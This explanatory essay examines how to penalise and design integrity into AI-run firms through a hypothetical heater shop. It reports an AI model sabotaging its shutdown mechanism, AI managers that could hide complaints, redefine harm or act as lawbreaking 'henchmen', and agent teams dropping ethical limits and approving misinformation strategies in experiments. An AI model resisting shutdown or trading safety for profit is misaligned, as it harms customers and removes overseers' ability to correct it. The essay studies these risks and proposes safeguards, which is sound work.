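Suppose the owner closes the heater company after the fire and opens another with the same model and instructions. Under Delaware's draft, a closing AIC can give known claimants a deadline of at least 120 days. For everyone else, including most of the 212 buyers, it can publish a single notice in a Delaware newspaper, after which they have three years to sue. They can claim what is left in the company and whatever the owner received after it dissolved. Profits she took out earlier are safer from claims, but she must repay any that she knew left the company with too little capital. A creditor might also still enforce her duty to replenish its capital.

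To rejoin the trial, the owner would have to report past judgments and investigations concerning the applicant and its "key personnel". But she could apply through a new company with no history, and the draft does not define key personnel. The form also need not include a question about which AI model ran the failed firm, though the committee could add one.

Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each new company to discourage people from creating many of them, but it may be too low to deter a single restart. The annual tax on an AIC would be $1,000, much less than the $5,000 repair, and the new company's capital still belongs to the owner's business until the next fire. They promise an answer to "criminal evasion through identity-switching" but never give one. In a footnote, they acknowledge that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might take all the money as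 dividends and close the company.

It is even less clear whether the AI manager loses anything. If its goal is to make this particular shop profitable, closing the shop defeats that goal. But if the goal is only for one of the owner's shops to make money, an unpunished copy of the AI in the new company can pursue it just as well.

In another Palisade Research experiment, mentioned by Arbel and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that this was their only copy and would never run again. Some models therefore seem to treat losing one copy differently from losing their only copy. If so, the possibility of a restart would weaken the threat of shutdown, because the model would have reason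 to expect another copy to run.

To stop this, the penalty has to follow the owner and the software. British courts can ban people from serving as company directors for up to 15 years, and a similar ban could stop an owner from starting another AI-run firm. American courts sometimes let creditors pursue a new company that merely continues the old one. An inspector could also require the second shop's AI manager to pass a test based on the original nine complaints before the shop opened.

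### Agents that weigh costs badly

The resource argument assumes a competent agent, but Claudius sold tungsten cubes below cost while trying to make a profit. An agent that overlooks its own costs may overlook a fine as well. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal incentives change. This is some evidence that models can respond to such incentives, but a real fine is harder to take into account than a payoff that someone has just explained. The fine arrives months after the decision, perhaps in a letter to the owner, and an AI manager with no record of that decision or the fine cannot learn from it. The resource argument therefore also requires the agent to find out about the consequences while it is operating.

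An inspector could test a particular AI manager by running copies of it on the nine complaints 100 times at each of several fine levels. Suppose the copies withdrew the heater in 40 runs with no fine, 55 with a $5,000 fine and 90 with a $50,000 fine. She could then reasonably expect fines to influence the shop. Results of 60, 48 and 57 would not support that expectation. She should also vary the wording of the penalty, because a manager that responds to "fine" but not to "civil penalty" is not weighing costs consistently.

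Until such tests exist, fines probably work mainly through the owner, who loses profit and can change the AI's instructions or model. An AI manager that does weigh fines accurately may still commit an offence if it remains profitable after the fine. That fault has to be corrected by changing how the AI makes decisions.

Some ways of preventing the same harm from happening again do not depend on incentives. A court can order the shop to install a complaints counter, and a developer can correct a model in every shop that uses it. Retraining one human manager does not correct the others, so an AI-run firm may be easier to reform in this respect than an ordinary one.

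### The retribution gap

Even with compensation and prevention, the tenth customer may still feel that nobody has been punished for what happened. In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher called this kind of problem a retribution gap. When someone causes serious harm, people want the culprit punished because they think the culprit deserves it. As robots cause more of the harm, people will look for a culprit among the robots and those who make or use them. Danaher argued that robots cannot deserve punishment and that their makers and users often won't either, which leaves no suitable culprit to punish.

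The owner of the heater shop deserves some blame because she chose to read nothing. But people who hear that the shop kept selling after nine warnings will want to punish someone who knew about the danger and ignored it, and no such person exists. The gap in her case is the difference between what that person would deserve and what a careless owner deserves. Punishing the company does not obviously fill this gap, even if the company is to blame. Arbel and colleagues quote an old complaint that corporations have "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked".

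Danaher feared that people would turn on scapegoats or lose faith in the law. There are some signs of pressure on lawmakers in Argentina. On 19 August 2026 the government dropped the idea of companies with no human participation and decided that automated companies must have a responsible person, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported. In late September, experts who spoke to the news agency EFE still called the plan a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). A responsible person gives the public someone to blame, but if she has no power over the AI manager, punishing her would be the scapegoating Danaher feared.

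He also saw a possible benefit, which is that people might respond to the gap by caring less about retribution and more about compensation and prevention. Many would find that hard to accept after a death. A court can still express blame without making anyone suffer, by finding publicly that the shop ignored nine warnings and requiring the owner to answer for it in person.

People might also demand that the owner delete the AI manager. A copy of the same model could be running another shop that afternoon, so deletion might only look like punishment. Deletion would also destroy the system that the inspector needs to rerun the nine complaints and find out why the heater stayed on sale.

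## Whether integrity can be designed into a firm's decisions

An AI manager that weighs fines accurately will still sell a dangerous heater if the sales bring in more than the fines are likely to cost. A designer could instead aim for a shop with integrity, meaning one that keeps its commitments even when breaking them would be more profitable and nobody would find out. Such a shop would withdraw the heater despite the lost profit. Experiments from 2026 suggest that designers can partly achieve this, mainly by giving one agent authority over safety and writing down what safety requires.

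### What integrity is

Philosophers disagree about what integrity consists of, and a decision procedure could have some of the proposed qualities more easily than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* reviews the main accounts, one of which treats integrity as coherence. For Harry Frankfurt, people are fully integrated when they have settled which of their desires to act on and endorse them without reservation. Bernard Williams emphasized the commitments that give a person's life its character.

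A decision procedure can easily be coherent. Webber (2023) points out that coherence does not require any particular motive, so it would not matter whether the AI manager cares about anything. But coherence is not enough for integrity. The encyclopedia describes a used-car seller who is wholeheartedly devoted to getting the highest price and lies to customers to get it. He is perfectly coherent, as is a heater shop whose only goal is profit.

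Cheshire Calhoun sees integrity as a social virtue. People who have it stand up for their best judgement in front of others who are also trying to work out what is worth doing. They do not hide their views or drop them for a reward and, unlike fanatics, they take other people's judgement seriously. An AI manager could do much of this. It could tell the owner that the heater is dangerous, repeat the warning when she objects, and give the inspector the same reasons. Claudius would not have met this standard, because it soon went back on its decision to end discount codes.

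Other accounts of integrity require a moral purpose. Lynne McFall imagines someone praising a man's integrity because he did not let friendship, justice or truth stand in the way of getting rich. Nobody could say this seriously, McFall argues, because a person who only wants a bigger bank balance has ruled nothing out. According to the encyclopedia, however, a ruthless wealth-seeker does have principles of a sort and rules some actions out. But he rules out only actions that would cost him money. A firm with integrity therefore needs at least one commitment that can conflict with profit, and a designer can write one in. Whether the firm would then have a moral purpose in the full sense depends on what one thinks an intention is.

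Business scholars draw a similar line between obeying rules and having values. A compliance programme tries to stop employees from breaking the law, mainly through rules, monitoring and penalties. Lynn Sharp Paine's *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994) recommended a strategy that keeps this concern for the law but also makes managers responsible for ethical conduct. The company defines its guiding values and builds them into its daily operations, until ethics becomes the "governing ethos" of the business rather than a burden on it. Pazdera similarly argues that AI governance stays weak if a company treats it as separate from its strategy and culture.

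Paine's strategy draws on "powerful human impulses for moral thought and action", but an AI-run firm has no staff with such impulses. Bowie, in *Organizational Integrity and Moral Climates*, argues that organisational integrity depends on a good moral climate, which includes norms of fairness and a view of the business as a cooperative enterprise. In an AI-run firm, the climate would have to come from the model's training, the owner's instructions, the notes the AI manager keeps and the messages its agents send one another. A designer can change all of these, and so has more control over the firm's climate than most chief executives have over their company's culture.

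### Two ways to decide about the heater

Suppose the shop would earn $60,000 by selling the heater for the rest of the winter. If inspectors discovered that it had kept selling the heater after nine complaints, they would fine it $500,000, but the chance of discovery is only 5%.

A weighing procedure treats the fine as a cost. A 5% chance of a $500,000 fine is an expected cost of $25,000, which leaves a profit of $35,000, so the firm keeps selling the heater. An exclusion procedure first removes every option known to expose people to serious harm and then picks the most profitable option left, so the firm withdraws the heater at once.

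| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Profit after expected fine | Weighing procedure | Exclusion procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $60,000 | Sells | Withdraws |
| 5% | $25,000 | $35,000 | Sells | Withdraws |
| 12% | $60,000 | $0 | Could do either | Withdraws |
| 20% | $100,000 | −$40,000 | Withdraws | Withdraws |

A shop using the weighing procedure stops selling only when the chance of detection is above 12%, if it could pay the fine. If it could lose only the $60,000 it already had and the $60,000 it would earn, it would keep selling until the chance of detection passed 50%.

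Weighing the expected fine against the profit also gives the shop a reason to hide complaints. At a 15% chance of detection, the expected fine is $75,000, so the shop would withdraw the heater and earn nothing from it. If settling complaints quietly cut that chance to 5%, the shop could expect to make $35,000, and it would spend up to that much to keep customers silent. A shop that had already ruled out selling the heater would have no such reason to hide the complaints.

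The exclusion procedure works only if the AI manager recognises the harm. If it misfiles the complaints, it will go on selling the product in good faith. Worse, requiring it to stop selling once it knows of a danger gives it a reason not to look for one. The designer therefore has to add a duty to investigate, for example after any two refunds for the same product.

The AI manager must also not redefine the harm. It could decide that scorching is cosmetic, that the customers misused the heater, or that a refund has put the matter right. These conclusions all sound reasonable, and any of them would keep the heater on sale without openly breaking the rule. The designer can make this harder by defining the harm in advance in terms that can be checked against a customer's message, such as "smoke, burning or overheating", and by sending doubtful cases to someone other than the AI manager.

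The definition also needs a threshold. Almost any electrical product will hurt somebody eventually, so a rule against every chance of serious harm would stop the shop from selling almost all of them. A competitor could also get a popular product suspended with two invented complaints. After a suspension, someone has to check the facts and be able to put the product back on sale. The encyclopedia mentions a view that rigidity and dogmatism defeat integrity just as hypocrisy does, and a shop would merely be rigid if it refused to sell the heater again after the manufacturer had fixed it.

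### Rules on permitted actions

The most direct way to build in an exclusion is software that blocks certain actions whatever the AI manager decides. For example, the shop's website could remove any product with two reports of overheating. This works even if the AI manager has no commitment to safety.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some evidence that such blocks work better than instructions. It compared a single agent acting for several people with teams in which each person had their own agent. In one setting, groups of 4 to 16 people ordered food or booked trips together, and one of them made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent placing the order was sent this request in at least 94% of the completed team runs, but had it in its working text when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of them, because it often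 ordered before reading its messages.

Written house rules against ordering early helped, but the teams still did much worse than a single agent. When the researchers reran the failed attempts with no change, Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5% of the reruns and Claude Sonnet 5 in 30.3%. When software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, the figures were 73.1% and 62.3%. The heater shop could likewise block each refund until the AI manager had opened the earlier complaints about that product.

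Such rules cover only what somebody foresaw. A rule about overheating won't stop the shop from selling a toy with lead paint. Legal scholars used to imagine law-abiding machines as programs with a short list of fixed rules, because they assumed computers could not interpret ordinary legal language. Language models can interpret it, which makes a broader approach possible.

### Training an agent to obey the law

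*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them any rights, and developers would have to design them to refuse illegal instructions.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their owner when they expect to get away with it. A good henchman avoids offences that are easy to detect and trace, because a fine would hurt its owner. They compare it to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who uses the weighing procedure and looks at the law only to predict what will happen to him. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described people who instead accept a law as a guide to their own conduct. An agent with this attitude would exclude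 illegal options from the start. O'Keefe and colleagues think that developers can build agents that act as if they had it, whatever their mental states.

The heater shop has a duty to report hazards within 24 hours. A law-following AI manager would report the heater, but a henchman would argue that the 24 hours never began because the shop has no employees.

Under existing law, employees have no duty to carry out an illegal order, and states grant charters only to companies with lawful purposes. The law assumes that a person who receives an illegal order can refuse it, and an AI manager that obeyed every instruction would remove that safeguard.

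O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws an agent should follow and how much legal risk it may take. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power and are unsure when the requirement would be justified elsewhere, so it might not cover a heater shop. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records the ideas of more than forty scholars who met in August 2025 to work on such questions, but it is not meant as a consensus statement.

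Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent for the legal half of the proposal in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality, but doubts that developers can train AI to keep obeying the law. The business simulations support that doubt, because Claude Fable 5 knew that price-fixing was illegal and still considered a disguised form of it.

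Even perfect obedience to the law would allow a great deal of harm. Kolt also expects AI agents to help write and interpret laws, including the ones that govern them. Obeying those laws would protect people less if the agents had helped to shape them.

### Constitutions and specifications

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec. These documents can rule out harmful acts that are legal as well as crimes, and an owner who uses the model gets the developer's restraints whether or not she wants them.

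An owner can learn what the developer wants from such a document, but she can learn how the model behaves in her business only by testing it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) graded behavior against Claude's constitution and found that the same model could follow it much less closely in a team than alone. They also graded OpenAI's models against the Model Spec, but they warn that nobody outside the company knows whether it trains models on that document.

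An owner can write her own specification. In the heater shop, it might put customers' physical safety before sales, list the signs of danger, and explain what the AI manager should do when unsure. Writing it would take her an afternoon, though the experiments on teams suggest that a document alone has a limited effect.

### Purposes the owner cannot rewrite

An owner who writes a safety rule in October can delete it in December, when the heater is selling well. The encyclopedia retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman with a similar worry. He plans to make a fortune and give it away, but he expects to lose his ideals as he gets older, so he makes his wife promise to give the money away even if he protests.

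The owner could bind herself in the same way by storing the safety rule where she can change it only with the approval of an outsider such as her insurer. Christine Korsgaard thinks the nobleman lacks integrity, because he treats his future self as a stranger instead of acting on a principle he could still endorse later. That may be a fair criticism of the owner too, but it would not matter to the tenth customer, who needs the heater withdrawn regardless of whose principles are behind it.

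Company law offers only a weak version of this protection. Courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, but they treat dissolution as an extreme measure. Delaware's draft lets the owner control the operating agreement and the AI agent's training, so she could remove a safety rule whenever she wanted.

A permanent rule also can't be corrected if it turns out to be wrong. Two reports of overheating are much more significant when a shop has sold 212 heaters than when it has sold 50,000. Bayern's company with 1,000 members would make a pure profit goal just as hard to change as a safety rule. It would be safer to let the owner tighten the rule alone but require the insurer's consent to loosen it. Even then, she could close the company and open another without the rule.

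### Dividing the work among agents

Many AI-run firms will use several agents, but these may not catch one another's mistakes. Shen and colleagues found that, with some models, a team of agents acted less ethically than a single agent. They set up an AI consultancy and an AI software team and gave them twelve tasks in which ethical conduct conflicted with business success. The ten consulting tasks were based on misconduct that US federal agencies had taken action against, such as discriminatory lending. On a scale from 0 to 1, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.55 higher than a single agent on the consultancy's business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics.

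The single agent sometimes refused the work, but refusals explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals also judged the teams' work less ethical. Transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split the job into narrow tasks, and ethical limits tended to disappear unless someone wrote them into a task. When an agent raised a concern, the others often ignored it and left it out of later emails. In the software team, one agent devised a strategy for recommending as much misinformation as possible and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent did, although it had built a more balanced system itself.

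Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested remedies in *Aligning AI Teams*. In their main experiment, one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The team had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everybody else would already cost an average of $1,445.

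With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then tested several changes to how the team worked, running each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table shows the average improvement over the unchanged team, and how much of that improvement came from agents testing the whole system, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

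| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 84% |
| A group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| A safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| A safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| A safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The manager put one of the programmers, the safety lead, in charge of the safety of the finished system and allowed it to change anyone's work. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the job. Only using both worked reliably across models. Having agents review one another's work did not work reliably, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety.

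Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in the unchanged teams ran fewer tests of the whole system and were less likely to fix harm they noticed. The document barely changed this behaviour and seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious in its own task.

The explanation fits a second task less well, in which teams built a news recommender that could win more views by spreading misinformation. The combination again worked best, but it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. In a third set of tests, based on the consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead raised teams of Opus 4.1 agents above the level of a single agent. All the tests used Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

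Suppose the heater shop has one agent for refunds, one for stock and one for prices. The refund agent reads about the scorched carpet but doesn't handle stock. The stock agent sees only that the heater sells well. Asking the three to check one another's work would probably change little. A safety lead that reads every complaint and can take any product off sale would have a much better chance of stopping sales of the heater.

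Agents can also have all the facts and still not act on them. In another setting tested by Paliskara and colleagues, patients' agents had to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving a routine patient. When the details of a patient's condition arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient in time and found the displaced patient a new appointment in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for a single agent. For 80% of the patients the teams missed, at least one agent had learned every relevant fact by the end. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a substitute, such as a place on a waiting list or advice on self-care.

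A refund for a dangerous heater is a substitute of the same kind, because it closes the complaint but leaves the danger. The researchers forbade such substitutes in the clinic by telling every agent to accept nothing except a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The success rate across all clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, exceeding the single agent's rate in both cases.

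Adding a leader helped only in some cases. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents share a limited computing budget, fewer of them did anything as the teams grew, and adding a team lead improved results at every team size. In the food and travel bookings, letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference, because the lead could also order before reading its messages. An owner therefore needs to find out why her agents fail before she reorganises them.

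### Pressure for results

An AI manager that shows restraint under ordinary conditions may stop doing so when it has a target to meet. The sepsis experiment gave single agents and teams the same cost target, which they could reach only by missing patients. With the most capable models, the single agent gave up much less safety to save money than the team did, so the target alone does not explain the teams' results.

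Instructions also affect how ethically agents act. Shen and colleagues mixed agents that had ordinary instructions with agents told to ignore ethics in a consultancy. The more agents had ordinary instructions, the more ethical its proposals were, but the worse they did as business. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of Opus 4.1 agents did worse on ethics than a single agent, whether the instructions were neutral or put business first.

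Better training helps in some tasks and not in others. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy and almost vanished in a version of the sepsis task. In the news recommender, the newer model behaved better both alone and in teams, but the gap stayed the same. Srinivasan and colleagues found that Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on sepsis and the smallest on news, so an owner cannot assume that a model that resists pressure in one job will resist it in another.

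Neither study raised a profit target step by step to find the point at which restraint failed. An auditor could test this by rerunning the nine complaints on a copy of the heater shop, first with the heater bringing in 5% of the shop's profit and then with it bringing in 60%. If the copy withdrew the heater in 98 of 100 runs in the first case and 55 in the second, the shop's commitment to safety would depend on how much profit it would lose by withdrawing the heater.

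### The sceptics' case

Some critics would say that designed integrity is only compliance. On this view, a shop that withdraws the heater because its software forces it to deserves no more credit than a car with a speed limiter. McFall partly supports them, since she holds that integrity requires the possibility of losing it. The encyclopedia answers that a perfectly virtuous person, who is never tempted, would then have no integrity, which is hard to believe.

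The critics are right that fixed blocks are a form of compliance, though they are useful as such. Paine's distinction between compliance and integrity still applies to the rest of the firm, and cases that no rule covers can show the difference. Suppose the shop has rules about overheating, and a customer writes that a lamp gave her child an electric shock. A shop that merely complies refunds the lamp. If the AI manager withdraws the lamp and warns the other buyers, even in runs where it has no reason to expect a check, it is acting on a commitment to safety that goes beyond its rules. This would make customers safer, although it would not prove that the AI has a conscience.

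Another objection is that the owner chooses the values. She can pick a henchman, define harm narrowly, or appoint a safety lead with no power. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the law should set a minimum that no owner can remove, and that laws passed by a democracy have a better claim to that role than anyone's private values. A developer's constitution adds another minimum, but it gives a few companies much influence over how thousands of businesses behave. An owner who dislikes both minimums can look for a model without them, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect there may be a market for one.

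Competition makes that market likely. A rival that keeps selling the heater can expect to make $35,000 more than a shop that withdraws it. Bowie asks whether a company run for profit can build in integrity and stay profitable. GPT-6 Astra made profits honestly in Andon Labs's simulation, which gives some grounds for optimism. But honesty towards suppliers may cost little, while withdrawing the heater would cost the shop $60,000 in sales.

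A fine could remove the rival's advantage, but with a 5% chance of detection it would have to reach $1.2 million, which a small shop could never pay. Lawmakers could instead require every shop that sells electrical goods to suspend a product after a set number of safety reports and to give a person or agent the authority to enforce the suspension. The careful shop would then lose nothing to a rival that obeyed the rule. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest requiring owners to show that an agent follows the law before they use it in a high-stakes setting. Staged tests could provide that evidence for a heater shop.
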